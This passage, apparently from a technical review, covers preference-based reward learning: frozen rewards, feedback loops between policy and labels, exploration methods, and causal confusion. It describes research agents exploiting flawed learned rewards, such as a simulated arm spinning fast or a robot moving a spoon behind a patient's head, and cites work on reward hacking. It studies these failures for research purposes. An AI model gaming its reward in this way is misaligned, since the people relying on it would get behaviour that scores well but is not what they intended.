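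With the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, this method beat, in all three games, an older one that predicts the ratings directly. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse in the treasure hunt. Ji and Chen got more reliable results by taking a vote among the 50 learned rewards on each comparison and fitting a new reward to the votes. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, agents trained on this combined reward outperformed those trained on a detailed reward designed by experts. A long period without feedback can therefore work well when the learned reward is good enough. The games are an easier test than FoodLava, because the agents also received the game's own reward for success during the feedback phase.

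Ji and Chen also found that the same person often gave very different ratings to nearly identical behaviour at different times. They think people's standards rise, so a person rewards an agent for exploring at first but later expects progress. Their charts show this inconsistency but do not clearly distinguish rising standards from lapses of attention. If standards do rise, freezing the reward later could improve it simply because the labels become stricter.

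### The same freeze with simulated labels

Bewley and Lecue had already frozen the reward at episode 100 in both tasks, using labels from a program, and the agents did well. They trained five agents per task, each with its own learned reward. The average final ground-truth return was slightly higher in FoodLava and slightly lower in LunarLander than with rewards learned from simulated labels on a fixed dataset. Freezing at episode 100 therefore does not cause the failure by itself.

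One of the FoodLava runs, which they picked at random, shows what a good early freeze looks like. For x ≥ 7.95, the upper part of its tree gave these rewards:

| Height in the maze | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|
| y from 6.00 to 7.49 | 0.54 |
| y from 7.49 to 8.06 | 0.85 |
| y of 8.06 or more | 1.10 |

The top box almost matches the food, which starts at x = 8 and y = 8. The learned reward is wrong below the food, where the ground truth gives 0 and the tree gives up to 0.85 per step. This error does little harm because the learned reward is higher in the food. An agent that stays just below the food for 150 steps gets a learned return of 127, while one that stays in the top box gets 165. The agent therefore always has a reason to continue into the food, unlike in the run with human labels, where the best box extended beyond the food.

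In this run, training on the frozen reward improved the agent's behaviour. At episode 100, the agent spent about as much time in a large box to the left, worth 0.13 per step, as in the food box. By around episode 250, it spent most of its time in the food box, with occasional failures. A frozen reward can therefore contain large errors and still lead to good behaviour, as long as the highest reward is in the right place.

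However, the algorithm found the final edge of the food box only between the eighth and tenth batches, after it had split that area, merged it and split it again at another threshold. If Bewley and Lecue had frozen the reward at episode 80, the tree would not have had this boundary, even though the program had already given 383 labels.

The program may have found the edge sooner than the person because it adds up the ground-truth rewards exactly. If one trajectory spends 150 steps in the food and another spends 149, the program labels the first as better and gives that label the same weight as a choice between food and lava. A person watching the two videos would hardly notice the difference and might rate the pair 5. In LunarLander, the program also counts the 100-point penalty for a crash, while a person has to judge from the video how hard the craft hit the ground.

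Random mistakes are a less likely explanation. *Reward Learning with Trees* tested a revised version of the algorithm on three simulated aircraft tasks, and performance did not drop significantly until about 20% of the simulated labels were wrong. Performance also held up with 250 labels instead of 1,000, or with 50 trajectories instead of 200. The agents in these tests planned with a learned model of the aircraft, so the figures may not carry over to FoodLava. The revised algorithm regrows the tree from scratch at each update, because the original method of extending the existing tree could get stuck with poor early splits. That weakness may have contributed to the errors in the human-labelled runs.

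### What a cleaner experiment would vary

A better test would give every agent the same number of frozen episodes and separate the number of labels from the time at which the person gives them. FoodLava would need five conditions, each followed by 300 frozen episodes:

| Condition | Labels by episode 100 | Further labels | Freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early freeze, few labels | 67 | None | Episode 100 |
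| Early freeze, many labels | 600 | None | Episode 100 |
| Late freeze, few early labels | 67 | 533 on behaviour up to episode 300 | Episode 300 |
| Late freeze, many early labels | 600 | 533 on behaviour up to episode 300 | Episode 300 |
| Early freeze, extra labels | 600 | 533 on behaviour up to episode 100 | Episode 100 |

Bewley and Lecue compared an early freeze that used 600 labels with a late freeze that used 67 early labels. The other conditions would help explain any difference between them. The most important comparison is between a late freeze with many early labels and an early freeze with extra labels. Both use 1,133 labels, but only the late freeze includes labels on the agent's later behaviour. If the late freeze leads to a better reward, the benefit comes from seeing how the agent responds rather than from having more labels.

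An experimenter could copy the agent and its reward at episode 100, then freeze the reward in one copy and continue labelling for the other, so that both conditions share the same early labels and chance events. Each person would give about 2,270 labels, which would take almost four hours at the ten labels a minute that Bewley and Lecue assumed.

The experiment would also need several labellers who have not seen earlier runs and do not know which condition they are labelling. Repeating the conditions for each labeller would show how much the results vary by chance. The experimenter should record the ground-truth return throughout the frozen phase and compare agents both at equal times after the freeze and after equal total training.

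Researchers could prepare cheaply for a study with people by simulating the labels first. A program could imitate possible human errors one at a time, such as ignoring small differences in return or judging a trajectory partly by where the agent is heading. If one of these errors reproduced the oversized food box when the reward was frozen at episode 100, researchers would know which kind of labeling error to study in people.

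Bewley's doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents* (January 2024), continued the work on learned reward trees. It lists thorough user evaluations in real-world settings among the remaining work.

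## How early errors shape the later training data

In the runs that Bewley and Lecue froze at episode 100, the learned reward was too high in places that the agent kept visiting, so further labels would probably have exposed the error. The opposite error is harder to find. If the learned reward is too low in a good state, the agent avoids that state, so the state is left out of the comparisons and the error can last even while labeling continues.

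### The loop between policy and labels

In online preference learning, the policy determines which behaviour people see, and their labels determine the reward that trains the policy. Freire and colleagues argue that the method of Christiano and colleagues can get stuck in this loop. Their argument goes like this:

1. Partway through training, the agent happens to reach a good state that nobody has compared with anything.
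2. The learned reward for that state is arbitrary, because no label has influenced it.
3. The agent already knows a mediocre state that people have preferred to worse ones, so its learned reward is fairly high. The arbitrary value is probably lower.
4. Reinforcement learning therefore steers the agent towards the mediocre state and away from the good one.
5. The good state rarely appears in later clips, so no label corrects its reward.

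Early errors in the learned reward can shape the later training data even when every label is correct and the reward fits all of them.

In a hypothetical example, an agent enters one of three rooms in each episode. People have compared rooms A and B many times but have never seen room C, the best one. The agent chooses each room with probability proportional to exp(r/T), where r is the room's learned reward and T, which falls during training, controls how random the choice is.

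| Room | Ground-truth reward | Learned reward | Visits at T = 1 | Visits at T = 0.25 | Visits at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 9% | 0.03% | almost none |
| B | 2 | 1 | 65% | 97% | 99.99% |
| C | 4 | 0.1 (arbitrary) | 26% | 2.7% | 0.01% |

The learned reward is right about A and B because only their difference of 2 matters. A label helps to correct room C only if exactly one of the two clips shows it. This happens in 39% of random pairs at T = 1, 5% at T = 0.25, and about 1 in 4,000 at T = 0.1. Once the agent has reached T = 0.1, there is an 86% chance that none of the next 600 labels will include room C.

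A few early comparisons between B and C would have prevented this. Under the learned reward, C has only a 29% chance of being preferred to B, but a person would nearly always choose C, so each label would raise C's learned reward a lot. The outcome depends on whether people see C before the agent stops going there.

If the arbitrary value for C had been 1.5 instead of 0.1, the agent would have visited C often and people would have confirmed that the room was good. If C had been a bad room, they would have corrected the value. The loop therefore tends to remove overestimates and preserve underestimates.

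Real learned rewards are less arbitrary than this, since a neural network gives similar values to similar states. That helps if the good state looks like other good states, but if it looks like bad ones, its learned reward will be low from the start.

### Tests of the loop in small tasks

Freire and colleagues found a hint of this problem in NoisyObs, the grid where most of the agent's observation is random noise. On a seven-by-seven grid, they varied the number of noise values from 5 to 500 and trained agents with 24 random seeds for 3 million steps. The best runs got worse with more noise, as expected for a harder task, but the runs also became more alike. The average return was higher with 50 noise values than with 5, where results varied widely between seeds. With 500, even the best runs were poor.

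Their explanation is that the policy can settle before people have compared enough different behaviour. Noise keeps the agent's actions varied, presumably because the policy reacts to the noise values too. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't isolate it, because extra noise values also make the reward harder to learn.

They then tried three changes to the algorithm, with 15 seeds per task:

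- *Slower policy learning.* A lower learning rate keeps the agent's behaviour varied for longer. Scores rose on NoisyObs and, modestly, on Branching, the task with ten choices in a row.
- *Random actions.* The agent took a random action in 10% of steps when it recorded trajectories for comparison. Scores rose substantially on Branching and on the task of comparing two sums, and were similar or higher everywhere else.
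- *A novelty bonus.* The agent got extra reward for states and actions that were rare in the comparisons, even if they were common in training. Scores rose on NoisyObs, Branching and the sums task, but were poor on ProcGoal and on the task of tracing a parabola. Both have a great many states, and the agent may have spent too much time exploring them.

The novelty bonus uses one network trained to predict the outputs of another network, whose weights are random and fixed. The first network trains only on trajectories that the algorithm submits for comparison. Where its predictions are poor, the comparisons have probably not covered similar behaviour, so the bonus is high.

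Of the three, the random actions provide the best evidence for the loop. Slower learning and a novelty bonus change how the agent trains, so they might help it find rare rewards even if the learned reward were perfect. The random actions were added only to the trajectories used for comparison, so most of their benefit should come from better labels.

Random actions help an agent find the reward mainly when its policy is almost right. In Branching, half of the random actions match what the agent would have done anyway, so it departs from its policy at 5% of the choices. If the policy is wrong at one of the ten choices, about 3% of trajectories reach the reward (0.05 × 0.95⁹). If it is wrong at five, about 1 in 4 million do. An agent that has settled on a very different policy from the best one therefore needs another way to find the best one.

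### Why early behaviour collects more labels

An early error can also last, even if the agent explores well, because most labels are about early behaviour. Bewley and Lecue show why with a short calculation.

Suppose a person gives K labels during a run of N trajectories, at a constant rate of K/N after each new trajectory. After trajectory n, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. If the program picks pairs at random, each pair can expect (K/N) × 2/(n(n − 1)) labels in that round. A pair becomes available when its later member, trajectory m, is complete, and stays available until the end. To get the total, we add up the rounds from m to N. Since 1/(n(n − 1)) equals 1/(n − 1) − 1/n, the intermediate terms cancel, and what remains is

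expected labels per pair = (2K/N) × (1/(m − 1) − 1/N)

Bewley and Lecue count the two orders of a pair separately, so their version has no factor of 2. The formula leaves out their rule against repeating a pair and their preference for promising trajectories.

With 600 labels and 100 trajectories, a pair whose later member is trajectory 11 can expect 1.08 labels. If the later member is trajectory 91, the figure is 0.013. The totals for the whole run are just as uneven:

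| Trajectories in the pair | Possible pairs | Expected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the first 50 | 1,225 | 441 |
| One from each half | 2,500 | 119 |
| Both from the last 50 | 1,225 | 34 |

The labels total 594 because the first trajectory has nothing to be compared with. Pairs from the first half get 13 times as many labels as pairs from the second half. A learned reward that ranks all the early pairs correctly and does no better than chance on the rest would predict 87% of the labels. If the agent performed poorly early on, those labels mostly separate bad behaviour from slightly less bad behaviour. Fitting them then does little to make the reward rank good trajectories correctly.

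Bewley and Lecue correct for this bias by collecting labels in increasingly large batches. They derive the bias mathematically but don't measure how much harm it does. The harm may be small, since the timing of labels made little difference on most B-Pref tasks.

Another remedy is to have people compare only recent behaviour, as the 2024 algorithm QPA does. This removes the bias towards early labels but makes the loop worse, since people then see only what the current policy does. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) criticise QPA for this in *PB²*, and criticise PEBBLE for the opposite fault of having people compare old trajectories that no longer resemble the agent's behaviour.

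### Lock-in when the reward is correct

An agent can also get stuck on mediocre behaviour when its reward is entirely correct. In that case, the problem is how the policy learns, and more labels would not help.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simple case. An agent chooses among several options with fixed rewards. Each option i has a score ηᵢ, and the agent chooses it with a probability wᵢ proportional to exp(ηᵢ). Standard gradient training changes the score at the rate

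wᵢ × (rᵢ − R)

where rᵢ is the option's reward and R is the agent's current average reward. An option therefore gains quickly if it is better than average and the agent already chooses it often.

Suppose three options give rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the agent starts by choosing them 30%, 20% and 50% of the time. The average reward is 0.5, so the scores change at rates of 0.15, 0.10 and −0.25. The first option pulls ahead of the second although they are equally good:

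| | Start | Later | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First good option | 30% | 69% | 95% |
| Second good option | 20% | 26% | 5% |
| Bad option | 50% | 5.5% | 0.05% |

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the ratio between two equally good options always grows in favour of the one that starts ahead. They leave open whether the leader's share approaches 100%, but in this example it does. The three scores' rates of change always add up to zero, so as the bad option's score falls without limit, the good options' combined score must rise without limit. The difference between their values of exp(−η) stays constant, so only the leader's score can rise without limit. The process slows down as the bad option disappears, because neither good option is then much better than average.

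The research group Geodesic calls this a "rich-get-richer" effect. In 2026 it simulated the effect with a more realistic form of training, in which the agent learns from a limited sample of its own choices. Runs that started with the two good options equal ended with very different balances between them, depending on which option the agent sampled first by chance. Larger samples and smaller learning steps reduced the differences between runs.

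The same effect can delay learning a better strategy. In another of Geodesic's examples, one strategy earns 0.8 and another earns 1. If the agent starts by choosing the first 30% of the time and the second 5%, and otherwise earns nothing, the average reward is 0.29. The worse strategy's score then rises at 0.153 and the better one's at 0.036. The agent learns the worse strategy first, and someone who stopped training at that point might conclude that the agent had learned the wrong goal.

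With exact gradients, this kind of lock-in is temporary. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every option with less than the highest reward eventually disappears, however unlikely the best option was at the start. In practice, training has a limited number of steps, and an agent that samples its own behaviour may not try a rare option in time.

The strength of the effect depends on the training algorithm. With a variant called natural gradient ascent, the ratio between equally good options stays constant. Geodesic cautions that its models are meant to aid intuition and do not prove that large AI systems behave this way.

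Distinguishing policy lock-in from an error in the learned reward is important because more training eventually solves the first but reinforces the second. When the ground-truth reward is known, a researcher can check the learned reward for the good behaviour that the agent avoids. If it is high, the policy has failed to find that behaviour, but if it is low, the agent is following the learned reward and only new labels can help. The two problems also worsen each other, since a policy that settles early gives people less varied behaviour to compare.

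One of Bewley and Lecue's RoboCar runs had both an error in the reward and limited exploration. The reward came from human labels on a fixed dataset. It was correctly highest within 1.16 units of the goal, but it also penalised leaving a narrow strip straight ahead of the car, because most of the successful cars in the recordings had driven straight ahead. Within 50 episodes, the agent had learned to avoid these penalties, and this habit limited its exploration. From then on, it mostly settled for moderate rewards. Its visits to the goal increased until about episode 700 of 1,000 and then declined.

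### Methods that explore more widely

Several recent methods try to show people more varied behaviour. SENIOR, by Ni and colleagues, adds a bonus for positions that are common in the labelled clips but rare in the agent's recent experience. The bonus is based on the ratio

density among labelled clips / density in recent experience

which the program rescales to between 0 and 1. If a position has a density of 0.2 in the labelled clips and 0.05 in recent experience, the ratio is 4. If the agent already goes there often, with a density of 0.4, the ratio is 0.5. The bonus shrinks over time, so that the learned reward eventually dominates.

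Besides adding this method to PEBBLE, Ni and colleagues added it to Meta-Reward-Net, an algorithm that also adjusts the learned reward according to how well the agent's value estimates fit the labels. The average success rate on the six robot-arm tasks rose from 54% to 97%. A competing method, which gives a bonus where copies of the learned reward disagree, reached 70% with the same base algorithm. On the door-locking task, 250 labels gave nearly perfect success, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more.

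SENIOR also changes which clips people compare, so exploration accounts for only part of this gain. When Ni and colleagues tested the two parts separately, each improved on the base algorithm, and the combination learned fastest. The exploration bonus contributed most in the handle-pressing task. In the door-locking task, the agent had concentrated its movements around the lock by 200,000 steps, while the agent with the disagreement bonus had not.

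However, SENIOR would not solve the three-room example. Room C does not appear in any labelled clip, so its density and bonus are both zero. The method sends the agent back to places people have already compared, which helps when the agent has drifted away from them but doesn't lead it to places nobody has seen.

PB² trains three agents on one shared learned reward. The anchor agent only maximises that reward. The other two also get a bonus for visiting states from which a separate network can identify them. If the network cannot tell the agents apart, it gives each a probability of 1/3, and the bonus is proportional to ln(1/3), or about −1.1. If it gives the correct agent a probability of 90%, the bonus is proportional to ln 0.9, or about −0.1, so the agents gain by visiting different states. An agent gets this bonus only while its learned return is at least 90% of the anchor's, which stops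 it from pursuing behaviour that is merely unusual.

Driss and colleagues show one run in which this breaks the loop. In a maze task, PB² and QPA started from the same four labels and learned similar rewards, which favoured a dead end in the upper left of the maze. QPA's agent was still there after 20 labels. The third of PB²'s three agents had found a better route by the twelfth label. Comparisons between its trajectories and the other agents' then raised the learned reward along that route, and all three agents were following it by the sixteenth label.

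The averages over five runs are less clear-cut. These are the ground-truth returns in the maze:

| Algorithm | 8 labels | 12 labels | 16 labels | 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PB² | 18.9 | 85.0 | 132.2 | 146.1 |
| QPA | 30.7 | 63.6 | 116.4 | 110.6 |
| PEBBLE | 33.2 | 80.6 | 91.4 | 98.1 |
| Three agents, separate rewards | 30.3 | 72.7 | 117.5 | 107.2 |

PB² did worst with 8 labels and best with 12 or more, although its lead at 12 was much smaller than the typical variation between runs. In an arena without walls, by contrast, PB² had a large lead with 4 labels but fell slightly behind QPA with 10. Exploration seems to matter most when labels are scarce relative to the difficulty of the task.

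The last row of the table reports a test of whether the bonus is necessary. Each of the three agents trained on its own copy of the learned reward, which was meant to make the agents explore in different directions because the copies would disagree about unfamiliar places. But the copies looked very similar, and the agents' paths overlapped. This is a problem for the many methods that use disagreement between copies to choose which clips people compare. If all the copies undervalue the same unvisited state, they do not disagree about it, so disagreement does not flag clips of that state for comparison.

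On four simulated walking and running tasks, PB² and QPA did about equally well when the labels were perfect, so QPA's narrower exploration probably didn't hurt its performance there. PB² did better when the simulated teacher answered at random on pairs whose returns differed by less than 10%. On one walking task, its return was about 750, compared with 400 for QPA. PB² probably did better because its three different agents produce clips that are easier to tell apart. Driss and colleagues say they based their teacher on B-Pref's Equal teacher, but that teacher calls close pairs a tie, which does less harm than a random answer. They did not test PB² with human labellers.

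The loop also affects language models that train on people's choices between their answers. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) points out that variety in these answers usually comes only from the model's own randomness, so people may never see a good answer that the model rarely gives. Some earlier methods tried to correct this by adding a bonus for reward functions under which the model could reach a high score. Li, Oh and Li prove that this bonus has no effect under the most common form of training, which penalises the model for moving away from its original version. The algorithm can raise the score by adding the same constant to the reward of every answer, which changes neither the predicted labels nor the model's behaviour. Their own bonus is larger for answers that the original model rarely gives, and it generally led to better results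 than training without a bonus.

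## How a frozen reward is tested

An experimenter can check a frozen reward in three ways, each stricter than the last. The first, which takes the least compute, is to hold back some labelled comparisons and count how many the reward ranks correctly. The second is to train an agent on the frozen reward and measure its ground-truth return. The third is for rewards learned online, where an agent called the *sampler* trains while the reward is still changing. The experimenter sets the sampler aside and trains a new agent, the *relearner*, from scratch on the frozen reward. In offline learning, every agent starts from scratch on a frozen reward, so the second and third checks are the same.

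### High accuracy and bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) compared accuracy with ground-truth return on simulated robots. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

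The trajectories for each task came from an expert policy with some of its actions replaced by random ones, from none to all in steps of 20%. A program then labelled every pair among 324 such trajectories by their ground-truth reward, which gave 52,326 labels. The test pairs came from 60 other trajectories. The learner's inputs included everything needed to compute the ground-truth reward. Agents then trained for a million steps on either the learned or the ground-truth reward, with three random seeds for each.

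| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97% |

The agents' returns show whether the reward or the reinforcement learning was at fault:

| Task | Agent trained on | Learned return | Ground-truth return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 |
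| Reacher | Ground-truth reward | 3.4 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 |
| Feeding | Ground-truth reward | 124.0 | 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 |
| Itch Scratching | Ground-truth reward | 10.3 | 248.4 |

In all three tasks, the agents trained on the learned reward got higher returns under that reward than the better-behaved agents did. If reinforcement learning had failed, they would have had low returns under the learned reward, so the problem was the reward itself.

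The running task HalfCheetah gave the opposite result. The agent trained on the learned reward had a ground-truth return of 1,237, compared with 3,447 for the other agent. But the other agent also had the higher return under the learned reward, 816 compared with 191, so this time the reinforcement learning had failed, although an experimenter who looked only at ground-truth return would have blamed the reward. HalfCheetah's reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the learner observes directly.

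More labels did not reliably improve results. As the number of labels increased from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326, the success rate in Feeding rose from 6% to 44% to 60%. In Reacher it rose only from 4% to 5% to 10%, and the ground-truth return was lowest with the most labels.

Test accuracy was high partly because the test pairs came from the same mixture of expert and random behaviour as the training pairs. Suppose each of the six noise levels supplied ten of the 60 test trajectories, and more random actions always meant a lower return. A reward that measured only how random the actions were would correctly rank the 85% of pairs with different noise levels, and half of the rest by chance. Its accuracy would be 92%, even with no information about spoons or targets.

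### Features that accompany good behaviour

The failures in these tasks are examples of *causal confusion*, where the learned reward favours a feature that accompanied good behaviour in the data but does not make behaviour good.

In Reacher, the agent folded its arm and spun it very fast. The learned reward correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but it also rose slightly with joint speed, because fast movement coincided with high reward slightly more often than not in the data. To see how such a small error can outweigh the rest of the reward, suppose the learned reward is minus the distance to the target plus 0.02 times the joint speed. If the recorded speeds lie between 0 and 5, the speed term adds at most 0.1 per step and rarely changes which trajectory ranks higher. An agent that spins at a speed of 100 gets 2 per step from this term, which can be more than it loses by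 missing the target.

In Feeding, the learned reward used the signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's, where the size of the difference would have been correct:

| Spoon position | Minus the size of the difference | Minus the signed difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front of the mouth | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind the mouth | −20 | +20 |

Nearly all recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where the two formulas agree. The agent learned to move the spoon towards the head and sometimes behind it. In Itch Scratching, the learned reward had the same flaw and also favoured certain movements of two arm joints, so the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

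Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions of learning to see what made these errors worse:

- *Irrelevant features.* In Reacher, the joint angles and speeds have no effect on the ground-truth reward. Performance improved greatly when the learner could not observe them, and the more of them it could observe, the worse the agent did. In Feeding, removing irrelevant features did not help, because the confusion involved the spoon's distance from the mouth, which is relevant.
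- *Model size.* Larger reward networks improved performance steadily only in Feeding with the full dataset. In Reacher, the largest network led to worse performance than the smallest.
- *Wrong labels.* B-Pref's Stoc teacher, which errs mostly on close pairs, mislabelled less than 3% of the data. Test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the agents did far worse. The same happened with the Skip teacher, which had done little harm in B-Pref's online tests.
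- *Hidden features.* When the learner could not observe the food in Feeding, the agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in 4% of attempts. An agent with the same limited view succeeded in 99% when it trained on the ground-truth reward.

When the food was visible, the agent in the last comparison succeeded in 97% of attempts. The rate in the main experiment was 60%, so the two experiments presumably used different settings.

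Itch Scratching remained unsolved even with more labels, a larger network, perfect labels and no irrelevant features. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The learner could observe all these quantities but did not combine them correctly. Performance rose sharply once the observations included a single indicator of whether a scratch had just occurred.

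The agents earned their false rewards by leaving the range of the labelled data, so Tien and colleagues tested a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour. The penalty was based on the output of a classifier trained to distinguish the labelled data from the agent's behaviour. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped, and performance became even worse. The classifier was frozen, like the reward, so the agent could exploit errors in both.

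### Human labels on fixed recordings

A program generated the labels in these experiments. Causal confusion also explains why agents failed in FoodLava and RoboCar with human labels from Bewley and Lecue's survey.

In FoodLava, one high-reward box covered the whole upper third of the maze, and about seven-eighths of it was outside the food. The agent learned to get through most of the maze but had no reason to continue to the food. Most recorded trajectories that reached the upper third went on to the food, and the algorithm divides a trajectory's score equally among its steps, so it could not identify which steps had earned the good labels. With the program's labels on the same recordings, the best box was also too tall, but the agents only sometimes stopped short of the food.

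The RoboCar reward had a second error, besides the penalty for leaving the strip straight ahead of the car. Inside the strip, when the car was more than 5.84 units from the goal, the reward was positive if the car faced more than about 124° away from the goal and negative otherwise. Bewley and Lecue trace this to the obstacles. Many successful cars first turned away to get round an obstacle, while many unsuccessful ones drove directly at the goal and got stuck.

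Two invented trajectories reproduce the effect. A successful car has a share of 1 per step and, while far from the goal, spends 40 steps facing away from it and 20 facing it. An unsuccessful car has a share of 0 per step and, also far from the goal, spends 10 steps facing away and 190 facing it, stuck against an obstacle. The average share is 40/50, or 0.8, for facing away and 20/210, or about 0.1, for facing the goal. A penalty for touching obstacles would have explained the difference correctly, and the car could sense contact, but the tree did not use that information. Bewley and Lecue suggest that people may not have penalised collisions consistently.

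Near the end of training, the top 10% of episodes by learned return included one in which the car reached the goal and one in which it drove straight ahead with the goal behind it.

### Changing the test pairs

Accuracy is a much stricter test when the experimenter changes the features that might have misled the learner. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built four tasks in which a robot arm must move the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two. They swapped the colours for the test.

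The table gives the accuracy, averaged over three seeds, of reward functions trained on images with labels from a program. It compares rewards learned from one task, from all four tasks together, and from all four with a stated reason for each label.

| Task | One task, same colours | One task, swapped | Four tasks, swapped | Four tasks with reasons, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 83% | 17% | 53% | 96% |
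| Push | 100% | 61% | 87% | 100% |
| Place | 98% | 46% | 83% | 100% |
| Pull | 100% | 5% | 59% | 98% |

An accuracy of 5% is far below guessing, so the reward in the Pull task depended almost entirely on colour. Training on four tasks together helped even without reasons, because the larger cube was not the same colour in every task. When the learner received the scene as numbers rather than an image, the damage varied more between tasks. Accuracy with swapped colours was 54% for Pick but 99% for Push.

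Each reason was a sentence such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the sentence into a vector ψ, and a trainable network turns each trajectory into a vector φ. The program splits φ into a part along ψ, (φ·ψ / |ψ|²)ψ, and a remainder. It then fits the network so that the part along ψ explains the label and the remainder is about equal for both trajectories. For example, if φ = (3, 4) and ψ = (1, 0), only the 3 should affect the preference.

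Not every label needs a reason. In the version without images, the method still reached 78% on Pick with swapped colours when three-quarters of the labels had none. Without any reasons, increasing the number of labels from 200 to 2,000 per task helped only slightly, which agrees with Tien and colleagues' finding that more data alone does not fix causal confusion. Agents trained on rewards learned with reasons also succeeded more often with swapped colours than agents trained on rewards learned without them. But the program always gave the correct reason, whereas people may give vague or mistaken ones.

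Rewards for language models can fail in the same way. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a task where the model must pick the odd one out of five foods. In the training data, four of the foods always belonged to one category, such as fruit, so "not a fruit" was enough to identify the answer. On other categories, the learned reward often did no better than the 20% expected from guessing. A method that also used unlabelled examples from the new categories learned the correct rule.

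Swapping colours works only if the experimenter suspects that colour might matter. Training an agent can also expose flaws the experimenter did not suspect, because the agent searches for high learned reward by itself.

### Training a new agent from scratch

An online reward can produce good behaviour in the sampler yet be useless for training another agent. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this in HalfCheetah with 2,000 simulated labels per run. They collected the labels in 50 rounds and varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps. If labels and training were spread evenly, each round had 40 labels, and the sampler trained for 20,000 steps between rounds in the shortest runs and 160,000 in the longest.

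For each training length, the experiment used ten learned rewards and five relearners per reward, or 50 relearners in total. Samplers that trained longer had higher ground-truth returns, but the relearners trained on their rewards had lower ones. A researcher who judged each reward by its sampler's returns would therefore have chosen the settings that produced the worst rewards for a new agent.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the labelled clips are responsible. With 8 million steps, the sampler soon ran well, so most of the labels compared good running with slightly better running. With 1 million steps, the clips ranged from poor to good. A relearner starts with random movements, so it needs a reward that leads from bad behaviour to good. The sampler learned its early skills from earlier versions of the reward and no longer depends on those versions.

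This suggests a drawback to the previous section's remedy for the surplus of labels on early behaviour. Moving labels towards later behaviour may help the sampler but leave a new agent with little guidance at the start. McKinney and colleagues did not test this directly. They changed the sampler's training time, which affects both its skill and the mix of clips, so the mix is a plausible but unproven explanation.

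The effect did not appear in a ten-by-ten grid where the agent has to reach one corner. More training made neither the sampler nor the relearner noticeably worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small grid, the sampler either finds the best policy for the learned reward in every round, so a relearner can only match it, or explores so little that learning fails completely. HalfCheetah also has a simple reward, so they caution that relearning failures in more complex tasks may have other causes.

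Rewards learned from demonstrations can also fail this test. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) used PointMaze, where a point has to get round a wall to a goal. With two versions of the algorithm AIRL, the agents trained alongside the learned rewards got returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as the −5.2 from training on the ground-truth reward. New agents trained on the same two rewards, now frozen, got −27.3 and −30.7, averaged over nine seeds. A reward learned from preferences passed, with new agents getting −5.6.

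### False peaks in a grid world

McKinney and colleagues also built a 20-by-20 grid to examine relearning failures more closely. A wall with a two-cell gap divides the grid into an inside half and an outside half, and the agent gets reward for staying inside. They used 20 seeds, and each run used 2,500 simulated labels on 30-step segments. They calculated a near-optimal policy for the learned reward instead of training a relearner by trial and error, so a poor result could not come from a failure of reinforcement learning.

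With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The samplers had mostly stayed inside, so there were few labels for the outside, and the network's values there were largely arbitrary. If one of these values was higher than any value inside, the relearner went outside to collect it.

When the reward was the average of an *ensemble* of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers' own performance hardly changed. Each network trained on a different random sample of the labels, so the networks' errors outside the training data tended to differ and partly cancel.

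Suppose each network's value in an unvisited cell is a random number with a standard deviation of 1, independent of the others. Among 200 such cells, the highest value from one network averages about 2.7. The mean of an ensemble of five networks has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.45, so its highest value averages about 1.2. If the best visited cell has a learned reward of 2, a single network almost always has a higher false peak among the unvisited cells, and the ensemble almost never does.

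Averaging networks cannot remove an error they all share. Five networks trained on the Feeding data would probably all learn the signed difference, because nearly all the recordings support it. McKinney and colleagues showed the benefit of ensembles only in the grid world, where unvisited cells caused the problem.

A more recent test had better results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts with a human-written reward and uses preference labels to learn a correction. It then freezes the corrected rewards and trains new agents on them in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring. The new agents performed almost optimally on all three tasks, with three seeds per task.

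Training the new agents for longer than the agents used during learning improved the pandemic policy but worsened performance in the glucose task. The paper recommends training a new agent for the same number of steps as during learning. This limits the damage, but it also means the frozen reward is reliable only up to a certain amount of optimisation.

The way this method collects labels may explain its better results. Every pair contains one trajectory from the current agent and one from a reference policy, which can be mediocre. The labels therefore still cover poor behaviour as the agent improves, which fits McKinney and colleagues' explanation of the HalfCheetah failures. Performance was largely unchanged when the reference policy was an untrained agent. But these rewards also started from a formula written by a person, which gives a new agent some guidance even where there are no labels.

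### The distance between two rewards

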